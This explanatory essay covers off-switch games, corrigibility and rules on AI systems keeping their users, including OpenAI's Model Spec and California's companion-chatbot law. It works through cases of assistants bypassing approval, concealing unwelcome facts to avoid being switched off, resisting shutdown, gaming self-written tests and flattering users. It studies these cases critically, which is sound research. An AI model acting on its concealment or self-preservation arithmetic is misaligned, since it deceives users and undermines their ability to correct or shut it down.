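In the original game, the person knows everything she needs to judge the action. Real assistants are often useful because they detect something the user can't, such as the post behind the driver's car. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025) study a version where the person and the assistant each have information the other lacks. They find that even an assistant with exactly the same goals as a perfectly rational person sometimes does best by avoiding the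 off switch.

In the main example, a user wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant writes code that suits one of the two versions, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code scores 0.

| User's system | Result of running code for version 1.0 | Result of running code for version 2.0 |
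|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks before running the code. A user with version 1.0 expects an average result of −1, so they refuse. A user with version 2.0 expects +2, so they agree. The average result over the four combinations is (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1.

The best plan is for the assistant to run the version 1.0 code without asking and to ask only about the version 2.0 code, which gives an average result of (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. The assistant bypasses the user half the time, and both of them do better on average. This plan occasionally gives a result of −1, but it avoids refusals in cases where the code would have worked.

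Garber and colleagues construct a variant in which the assistant asks the user less often when she knows more. Her operating system has three possible versions. When she knows only whether her version number begins with 1 or 2, the best plan is for the assistant to ask about both kinds of code. When she knows the full version number, the best plan is for it to ask about one kind and run the other without asking. The average result rises from 1 to 1.33, but she has less control.

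Letting the assistant send a limited message can also make it defer less. But if it can pass on everything it has observed, always deferring is again among the best plans. For a parking system, this favours showing the driver a camera picture of the post over sounding a beep. If she can see what the sensors detect, nothing is lost by leaving the decision to her.

If a user ignores what the assistant's choice to ask reveals, giving her better information can lead to worse results, so an assistant could have a reason to keep her less informed. Garber and colleagues don't establish how often such situations arise in practice. They also caution that the score in a game may leave out some of what people want, so a higher score doesn't by itself justify avoiding the off switch.

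Both games assume that asking does not reduce the payoff, but in the disengagement models every question is another interruption. If asking reduces the payoff by c in the first example, waiting is worth 0.6 − ε − c. With an error rate of 20%, the robot should stop asking once c exceeds 0.2. An assistant that protects its user's attention will therefore ask for approval less often, which also gives the user fewer chances to correct it.

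### A truth the user does not want to hear

Suppose a car's assistant detects that its driver brakes later than she did a year ago and may need an eye test. Telling her would prevent 0.5 errors on average, but it would add 0.02 to the chance that she takes offence and turns the assistant off for good. Its remaining use would prevent 60 errors, as in the earlier example with 2,000 decisions ahead. The expected loss from telling her is 0.02 × 60 = 1.2 errors, which is more than 0.5, so under the switch-off rule the assistant should conceal what it has found.

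The argument for concealment is serious. If the estimates are right and only errors count, staying silent prevents 0.7 more errors on average, and the driver is the one who benefits. Anyone who accepts silence in the garage because of a similar calculation has to explain why this case is different.

One difference is that she can already see the wall in her garage, so the assistant's silence keeps nothing from her. If it says nothing about her braking, she lacks a fact she could use to decide whether to see an optician or drive at night. She may reasonably take its silence to mean that her driving is fine, even though the assistant has not lied.

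The cases also differ in whether users would consent. Many drivers would agree in advance to a system that stops beeping in their own garage, but fewer would agree to one that withholds worrying news in case they stop using it. A practical test is whether the assistant could explain its silence to the user without defeating the purpose. "You know this garage" passes, but "You might have switched me off" fails because it would provoke the reaction the silence was meant to avoid.

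The calculation also depends on the system's estimate of its own worth. With these numbers, concealment is better only if the remaining use is worth more than 25 avoided errors. If the assistant prevents 0.01 errors per decision rather than 0.03, its remaining use is worth 20 avoided errors, the expected loss falls to 0.4, and it should tell her. An assistant that overrates itself therefore has more reason to conceal information. Its developer is poorly placed to correct the estimate because it may earn money from continued use.

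Concealment can also make the remaining use worth less than 60. The driver may rely on the assistant's silence and delay an eye test, or she may later discover what it kept from her and trust it less. A fall of 1.2%, to 59.3, is enough to cancel the advantage of staying silent.

Finally, she may be right to switch the assistant off. Some drivers who hear the news will decide to drive less and no longer need the assistant, so nothing is lost when they deactivate it. If that is true of more than 58% of the extra deactivations, the expected loss falls below 0.5 and the assistant should tell her the news. The rule can't account for this when it uses one value of V for everyone.

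The arithmetic could still favour concealment after all these corrections. But the assistant can't easily measure the corrections for trust and for justified departures, and leaving them out makes concealment look better than it is. A designer therefore has good reason to rule out concealing facts the user doesn't know but would want to. The assistant could still wait until she has parked before telling her, as long as the delay is short and doesn't depend on whether she might switch it off.

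### Leaving continued use out of the reward

The simplest safeguard is to reward the assistant only for the user's correct decisions, as Steyvers and Mayer do, while still letting it predict her engagement. This removes the incentive to keep a user whom the assistant cannot help. It does not prevent concealment, because concealing the news in the example avoids 60 errors, and the assistant is rewarded for these as correct decisions.

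*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) makes this argument for AI systems in general. It considers a system that treats its goal as settled, meaning it sees no chance that a human override could correct the goal or its own errors in pursuing it. Any possibility of an override then reduces how much of the goal the system can expect to achieve. A goal of promoting human welfare rules out harming people, but it doesn't rule out making them less likely to use their power to intervene. In the extreme case, people still have an off switch but never have occasion to use it.

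Clark accepts that this shows only that a system has an incentive, not that it will act on it, since it may lose more than it gains by doing so. The incentive also disappears if the system expects to learn something from an override, as in the off-switch game. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) criticises the older arguments that Clark builds on. An agent may have several goals, including respect for people's preferences, and some can conflict with staying switched on, so whether it resists shutdown depends on how it weighs them.

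Evidence from current language models does not settle the question. Thorstad describes tests in which some models carried on with a task despite a warning of shutdown, and clearer instructions greatly reduced or removed this behaviour. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), de la Fuente and Conmy trained small models to argue for their own continuation, and the models also did so in situations outside the training data. This suggests that a model that has learned such behaviour can extend it to new situations, but not that the behaviour arises in ordinary assistants.

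The discount factor can keep the problem from appearing in a product. At 0.95, the expected loss from telling the driver is only about 0.01 errors, so the assistant tells her. The assistant conceals the news only when the discount factor exceeds about 0.999. A company that lengthened its assistant's planning horizon could therefore make it less candid without changing the reward.

### Allowing silence but not persuasion

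Another approach is to let the assistant choose when to speak but forbid it from trying to change the user's mind about keeping the assistant. This rule would prohibit the pleas and hints that companion apps used when people said goodbye, but would still let the parking system stay quiet at home.

Thorstad sets out a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that helps explain why such a rule needs to stand apart from the assistant's other goals. Thornley considers an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, make someone less likely to press it, or make someone more likely to press it. Under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what would happen if it stayed on will reliably act to prevent the button from being pressed. One assumption is that the agent judges its options only by their results, not by whether they involve interfering with the button. The theorem would not apply to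 an assistant that treated interference as bad in itself.

The rule permits all silence, including concealing the driver's slow braking. A better version would let the assistant withhold redundant advice and briefly delay other messages, but not withhold something because the user might react by leaving. Compliance would then depend on the assistant's reason for staying silent, which is harder to check than whether it stayed silent.

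The second weakness is that an assistant can persuade people without words, as the table-clearing robot did when it failed on purpose. An assistant could also save its most impressive advice for the days before a subscription runs out. The timing would look harmless in any single case, so an auditor would need records from many users to notice the pattern.

### Removing the incentive to influence the user

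Designers can also change what the assistant gains from influencing people. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) divides the world into parts the agent may use to earn reward and "delicate" parts, such as a person's political beliefs, that it should not use as a means to an end. A part is delicate if its right condition is hard to define and deliberate influence on it can easily do harm.

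The method evaluates each action as though the delicate part would develop as it does under some default behaviour. In the paper's teaching example, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way, and the agent could push him into a river. An ordinary agent pushes him. Under the new objective, the agent calculates as if he would stay on the path whatever it did, so pushing him has no value and the agent takes the long way.

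Farquhar and colleagues also simulated a recommender whose users became more interested in whatever topics it showed them. They treated users' preferences as delicate but left the recommender free to earn loyalty through good recommendations. The method slowed the drift in preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy. Some drift remained, as it did even when recommendations were random. Removing an incentive therefore doesn't remove side effects, and the method makes an agent safe only if those side effects are unlikely to do harm.

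The difficulty with an advising assistant is choosing what to treat as delicate. If the designer chooses the driver's attention in the earlier two-step example, the parking system calculates as if her adherence stayed at 100%. It warns her at home because it calculates a total of 1.00 + 1.00 = 2.00 for a warning and 0.98 + 1.00 = 1.98 for silence, but her actual total after the warning is 1.84. Treating attention as delicate therefore makes the assistant as short-sighted as one with a myopic objective.

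If the designer instead treats only her decision to switch off as delicate, the system behaves well in both cases. The parking system can still plan for her attention, so it stays silent at home. The assistant ignores the possibility of deactivation when deciding whether to tell her about her braking, so it tells her. Attention and the decision to switch off are harder to separate in practice, because a driver who stops looking at the display has usually also formed an opinion about whether the system is worth keeping. Steyvers and Mayer's engagement state combines the two in a single number.

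### Planning one step at a time under human approval

The assistant doesn't have to do the long-term planning itself. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, train an agent to maximise only

immediate reward + approval

where the approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later on. The agent can learn to act with foresight, but only where the overseer understands and endorses the plan.

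In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a piece of code and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests so simple that almost any code would pass. With the new method, it earned a lower measured reward but wrote better code, according to separate high-quality tests. The researchers prove that an agent trained with the new method has an incentive to influence its present situation and the overseer's approval, but no incentive to set up rewards at later steps.

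In the parking example, an overseer could deduct 0.16 for a warning at home, the amount the driver loses from one in the unfamiliar car park. The warning then scores 1.00 − 0.16 = 0.84 and silence scores 0.98, so the assistant stays silent. The overseer could also refuse to deduct anything for the risk that the driver leaves after hearing about her braking. The assistant would then tell her, because the 0.5 avoided errors count in full. People would decide which reasons for silence are acceptable, and they could write them down for others to examine.

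This moves the problem to the overseer, who may work for a company that wants to keep its users. The approval must also not depend on the observed results of the agent's actions. If a company kept adjusting the approval according to which messages made users stay, the assistant could again learn to retain users through plans that nobody had examined.

The method also doesn't prevent flattery, since a single flattering reply can win approval immediately. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend combining the method with others. They note that an agent trained this way won't discover good strategies that its overseer can't understand. They advised against using the method on the systems of early 2025, which they thought posed too little danger to justify the possible loss of performance.

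### Putting the off switch above the task

Corrigibility is a system's readiness to let people correct it or shut it down. Soares and colleagues, who set out the idea in 2015, also required that a corrigible system not manipulate or deceive its programmers. For an assistant in a car or phone, this requirement would need to cover users too, since they are the people who can switch it off in daily use.

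One of their proposals, utility indifference, adjusts the system's goals so that it neither gains nor loses when someone presses the button. For an advising assistant, this would set the loss from deactivation to zero. The assistant would then tell the driver about her braking, but it would also give the warning from the earlier example that prevented 0.05 errors and lost 0.06 through reduced use. Its goals would give it no reason to avoid annoying people into leaving, unless its designer keeps a separate term for their attention.

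Goldstein and Robinson, in *Shutdown-Seeking AI*, go further and propose systems whose only final goal is to shut down. People would block the shutdown until the system had done useful work. If it learned to get around the block, it would turn itself off instead of doing harm. The obvious objection is that such a system would manipulate people into shutting it down. Goldstein and Robinson reply that the result would only be a shutdown. This reply is reassuring for a dangerous system in a laboratory, but a parking system with this goal would have a reason to beep until the driver turned it off, and she would then lose its help in the unfamiliar car park.

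Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, ranks several goals instead. In descending order, the system should:

- defer to people by waiting for their approval
- keep the off switch working
- say only true things
- avoid irreversible effects
- do its task well

Each goal has a weight, and the weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for failing a higher-weighted goal. Suppose deference has a weight of 10 and the task a weight of 1, with task results between −1 and 1. Acting without approval changes the deference score from 1 to −1, which loses 20 points, while the largest possible improvement on the task gains 2.

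Nayebi proves that an assistant with suitable weights always waits for approval in a version of Garber and colleagues' game, even under the patterns of information that would otherwise make it avoid the off switch. If the assistant learns its goals imperfectly, the bound on its chance of failure in a single round grows in proportion to the errors. He also proves that corrigibility and benefit are independent, so an assistant that always obeys the switch can be useless or harmful, and one that ignores it can do good.

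However, the ranking does not stop the assistant from staying silent about the driver's braking. Nayebi's measure of truthfulness gives full marks if every message the assistant sends is true, and an assistant that sends no message about her braking meets that standard. Silence also meets the goal of keeping the off switch working, because the switch would still work if someone used it. The decision therefore depends on the task, and the long-run calculation there can still favour concealment. To prevent this, the designer would have to add a duty to disclose certain facts and rank it above the task.

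Nayebi's guarantee that people will benefit on balance also assumes that they switch the system off whenever what they know suggests it is doing harm. A user can't do this if the assistant has withheld the relevant facts. The rule of always waiting for approval also suits advice poorly. An assistant that asks permission to give a warning has already interrupted the driver, and if it asks every time, she may start to approve without reading.

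Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax", meaning that they make systems perform worse. He criticizes research motivated by the risk of catastrophe, and thinks better evidence of that risk should come before accepting worse performance. For a parking assistant, the tradeoff depends on the safeguard. Keeping the off switch within reach has little downside, whereas asking for approval before every warning could remove most of the benefit.

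### Letting users set the frequency

The user can also make the trade-off herself by setting the penalty β or the limit on messages described earlier. If the driver turns off warnings at home, she gets the better total of 1.98 from the parking example. The car then only has to recognise her garage, not estimate her patience or predict whether she will leave.

A limit can also restrain an assistant without giving it a reason to hide bad news. Suppose the driver allows one message a day and the assistant has three to choose from. The warning in her garage would prevent 0.02 errors, the warning in the unfamiliar car park 0.40, and the news about her braking 0.50. If the assistant ranks messages only by their benefit to her, it tells her about her braking first. The switch-off rule would have suppressed that message because it subtracts an expected loss of 1.2 from the benefit.

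With a strict limit on interruptions, the driver in the same example would hit the post in the car park. Urgent warnings therefore need to be exempt, and someone has to decide what counts as urgent. The driver might also want few interruptions overall but still want to hear about anything that affects her safety, so she needs a way to choose topics as well as frequency.

People can also set the limit badly. A driver who overrates her parking may turn off warnings she needs. The assistant could occasionally show her a factual record of what happened without them. It might report that it withheld 40 warnings last month, and that she parked cleanly 39 of those times and scraped the car once. If it reported only the scrape, it would be arguing for its own use. The full record lets her decide whether avoiding the warnings was worth the scrape.

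## What developers and lawmakers allow a system to do to keep its users

A user can limit how often an assistant messages her, but she can't control what its developer rewarded it for or see its reasons for staying silent. Some developers publish rules about both, and California has a law on companion chatbots. Such rules can restrict either the goal of keeping users or particular ways of pursuing it, such as flattery.

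### Staying in use as a means and as an end

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. In the version of 27 October 2025, a rule called "No other objectives" allows a model to pursue only goals that follow from the instructions of OpenAI, developers who build products on the model, and users. OpenAI's examples of goals the model must not adopt on its own include revenue for the company, self-preservation and evading shutdown. Neither developers nor users can override this rule.

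However, a model may consider such factors when doing so is "strictly instrumental" to following its instructions. Suppose a driver tells a parking assistant built on such a model to prevent as many scrapes as it can. Staying silent in her own garage keeps her attentive to warnings in an unfamiliar car park, so the assistant could consider how she is likely to react to a warning, but it could not try to stay switched on for its own sake.

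This wording doesn't settle whether the assistant may conceal that the driver is braking more slowly than a year ago. In the earlier calculation, concealment prevented more errors than telling her, so it would also serve an instruction to prevent errors. Other parts of the document count against concealment. OpenAI compares the model to a conscientious employee who may push back but respects the user's final decisions, and an assistant that hides news to stop her leaving interferes with such a decision. By default, the model also may not mislead a user by deliberately withholding information that would materially change her understanding of the truth. That would probably include the news about her braking. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes truthfulness as a default that only explicit instructions can change, so a general instruction to prevent scrapes would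 probably not justify the concealment.

The ban on other goals is clearer once the user tells the system to stop. Her request replaces the instruction the system was following, so staying on no longer serves any instruction. Before then, the system could still try to make her less likely to ask, which is the gap Clark identified in systems with harmless goals.

A developer's instructions can also give a model the goal of keeping users. If the maker of a companion app told the model to lengthen conversations, the model would not be adding a goal of its own by complying, so "No other objectives" alone would not forbid it from doing so. OpenAI's promise never to use hidden instructions to compromise a model's objectivity applies to its own products, such as ChatGPT, not to apps that other companies build.

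OpenAI illustrates the ban on seeking revenue with a user on the free plan who wants quick coding hints and help with emails and has little money to spend. The model should compare the plans and mention that the free one may be enough, without telling her that she should definitely upgrade. OpenAI points to the potential conflict of interest, which also arises when a subscriber asks whether to cancel. By the same reasoning, the model should tell a subscriber who rarely uses the paid features that she could do without them.

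### Agreeing on interruptions in advance

Some assistants carry out tasks for the user, such as booking travel or changing files, and have to decide when to ask for permission. OpenAI warns that repeated confirmations of trivial steps could "habituate" users to approving everything. Its solution is for the model and the user to agree on a scope, which sets out what the model may do, what it may spend and when it must ask again. In one example, a model arranging a business trip to London confirms the flights, hotel area, transfers, $4,000 budget and 24-hour deadline with the user in a single message, and can then make the bookings without further questions.

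The model is not allowed to go beyond the agreed scope, even when doing so seems to be in the user's best interest. This would rule out the best plan in Garber and colleagues' file-deletion game, which was for the assistant to run the version 1.0 code without asking and ask only about the version 2.0 code. But the user could agree to that plan beforehand, and given the numbers in the game, she would have no reason to refuse.

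| User's system | Average result if the assistant always asks | Average result under the agreed plan |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Version 2.0 | 2 | 2 |

A user with version 1.0 gains from agreeing, and a user with version 2.0 loses nothing on average. Getting the user's agreement in advance therefore provides the full benefit of bypassing her while leaving the decision to her. Real users would need to understand the plan well enough to judge it, which is harder than approving a travel budget.

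Every scope must also include a shutdown timer. When the time runs out, the model stops until the user confirms a new scope, so someone who loses interest in an agent doesn't have to find an off switch. This default suits a task such as booking a trip, but it would work badly for a collision warning, because a driver who forgot to renew it would lose her protection without noticing. IIHS suggests the opposite default for speed warnings, which would switch back on each time the car starts.

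OpenAI also wants models to prepare for being shut down abruptly, for example by saving a backup before an irreversible step. A user who knows that stopping an agent halfway will not ruin her files has less reason to let it continue when she has doubts.

### Return visits as a measure of success

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (4 August 2025), OpenAI says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It adds that less time in the product is often a sign that the product worked. But OpenAI also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because it regards return visits as evidence of usefulness, and it expects people to keep subscribing if ChatGPT helps them.

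A company that tracks return visits but doesn't train its model to increase them can still select for retention when it chooses which version to release. Suppose that with one update, 40% of users return the next month and 70% get what they came for, while with another, 43% return and 66% get what they came for. If the company releases the second update because of its higher return rate, it has selected for retention. OpenAI doesn't explain in its statement which measure would decide such a case.

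OpenAI made a more specific commitment in March 2026, writing that it intends to optimise responses for the benefit of users and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". This restricts the company's own goals in training, which a model can't choose. But OpenAI still judges which time is beneficial. A lonely user who chats for three hours every night may rate each conversation highly and see her friends less often, and the company could count those hours as beneficial or not.

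The Model Spec also describes only the model, not the whole product. If a separate part of an app decides when to send notifications that bring users back, the document probably wouldn't cover those decisions, even though the phone experiments showed how strongly such choices affect use.

Since August 2025, ChatGPT has shown a reminder during long sessions that asks whether it is a good time for a break. The two buttons in OpenAI's illustration read "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful", so neither is labelled as a way to stop. Users may also learn to dismiss the reminder, as clinicians dismiss drug warnings. OpenAI could test whether it works by withholding it from a random share of long sessions and comparing how soon people stop.

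### California's law on companion chatbots

California's governor approved *Senate Bill No. 243* on 13 October 2025. It covers chatbots that respond in a human-like way, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. Its duties apply to the operator, meaning whoever makes the chatbot platform available to users in the state.

The law exempts bots that people use only for customer service, productivity or technical assistance, as well as some video game characters and voice-controlled speakers. It therefore does not cover a parking assistant or a hospital alert. A general chatbot is harder to classify because the definition depends on what a system can do, so one that both helps a user with spreadsheets and consoles them could be covered.

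| Who is protected | What the operator must do |
|---|---|
| Anyone who could reasonably mistake the chatbot for a human | Give clear notice that it is artificial |
| All users | Maintain and publish a protocol on suicide and self-harm, including referrals to crisis services |
| All users | Disclose that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors |
| Users the operator knows are minors | Tell them they are talking to AI |
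| Users the operator knows are minors | By default, remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human |
| Users the operator knows are minors | Take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and direct sexual encouragement |

The break reminder is the only duty that concerns the length of use. It applies to "continuing" interactions, so a 15-year-old who chats with a chatbot for two hours every evening, or 14 hours a week, might never receive one if each evening counts as a separate interaction. An operator that doesn't know her age doesn't have to remind her.

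The state legislature seems to have considered broader rules. A California State Assembly analysis, apparently of an earlier version of the bill, describes a notice that the chatbot is not human, given at the start of every interaction and at least every three hours afterwards. The analysis does not limit this notice to minors. It also covers a provision on "usage, or response rates". The enacted law omits that provision and sets no limit on designing a chatbot to increase use.

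The law therefore doesn't prohibit a companion app from predicting that an adult is about to leave and timing a message to keep her. It has no rule about how a chatbot may reply when she says goodbye, so the guilt and suspense that De Freitas and colleagues found in such replies don't by themselves violate it. They could still violate other laws, because the California Legislature specified that the new duties add to existing ones.

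The law places more restrictions on what a system may leave unsaid. A chatbot's planner might calculate that referring a distressed user to a suicide hotline would make her close the app and miss later conversations that would help her. The operator must still have a protocol that provides for the referral. The law thus gives certain messages priority over any calculation about continued use. Nayebi's list of goals lacked this kind of ranked duty to disclose, but the legal duty covers only a few subjects, which do not include facts such as a driver's slower braking.

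### Restricting the goal or restricting the means

OpenAI's rules and the California law overlap very little, because the rules restrict which goals the model and the company may pursue, while the law mostly requires specific messages.

| Text | Keeping users as a goal | Means of keeping users | Predicting departure to choose when to speak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Spec, October 2025 | Self-preservation and revenue barred as ends, allowed where strictly instrumental to instructions | Flattery and misleading omissions discouraged, steering towards paid plans limited | Seemingly allowed if it serves the instructions and doesn't mislead the user |
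| OpenAI's commitments on training and success | Revenue and "non-beneficial" time rejected, return visits watched | Compromising objectivity through hidden instructions ruled out in its own products | Not addressed |
| California's law | Not restricted | Notices and crisis protocol required, break reminders for known minors | Not restricted, except that required messages must still appear |

Outsiders can check a rule about the means a company uses to keep its users more easily than a rule about its goals. De Freitas and colleagues found manipulative farewells using only conversations with the apps, and a regulator could repeat their audit without access to the company. To check a rule about goals, the regulator would have to know what the company rewarded during training and how it chose between versions. A reply that pleads with the user to stay could come from a reward for retention or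 from fiction in the training data, and only the reward would break a ban on making retention a goal.

A rule that lists forbidden tactics leaves out those nobody has thought of. For example, an assistant could save its best advice for the week before a subscription ends without saying anything the rule forbids. A ban on rewarding models for retaining users would remove the incentive for such tactics, including those not on the list. It couldn't replace rules about flattery, though, because a model can also learn to flatter from users' approval of single replies.

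A ban on the goal also causes a problem if it forbids the assistant from predicting the user's attention at all. The assistant would then warn the driver in her own garage, as it did when its designer treated her attention as delicate. OpenAI's distinction between means and ends avoids this problem, but someone must establish why the assistant stayed silent.

### Whether models follow the published rules

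In the clearest known breach, an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively agreeable, although the company's rules already discouraged flattery. OpenAI withdrew the update. *SpecEval* (2025), which examines how well models follow their developers' specifications, reports that OpenAI linked the change partly to an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The written rule did not prevent this training signal from encouraging flattery, much as the simulated users' ratings did in Williams and colleagues' experiments.

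OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec. The document usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead, so training may not have caught up. Training can also teach the wrong behaviour by accident, can't cover every situation, and sometimes produces the right answers for reasons that fail elsewhere. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its Claude models, and it plays a crucial part in their training. When Anthropic published it, the company also cautioned that Claude's outputs "might not always adhere" to the document's ideals.

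*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests that OpenAI built to measure how well its models follow the Model Spec. OpenAI reports that newer models comply better and believes that most of the improvement is real. A small part arises because the company judged older models by rules it wrote after training them.

The tests cover as many rules as possible with a few representative examples of each. This suits behaviour that appears in a single reply, but rare concealment would be hard to catch. If a model withheld unwelcome news in 1% of the relevant conversations, a test with five such conversations would miss it 95% of the time. A tester would need about 300 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and would also need to know what the model had noticed and left out in each case.

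From 1 July 2027, California will require chatbot operators to report each year how many crisis referrals they issued and what protocols they have for suicidal thoughts. The law limits the reports to this information, so they will not include how long people stay, how many minors stop after a break reminder, or what chatbots write to users who are leaving. People who suffer actual harm from a violation can sue for the greater of their losses or $1,000 per violation, but a user who stayed because of a well-timed message would have no claim under this law unless the operator had also broken one of the duties the law lists.
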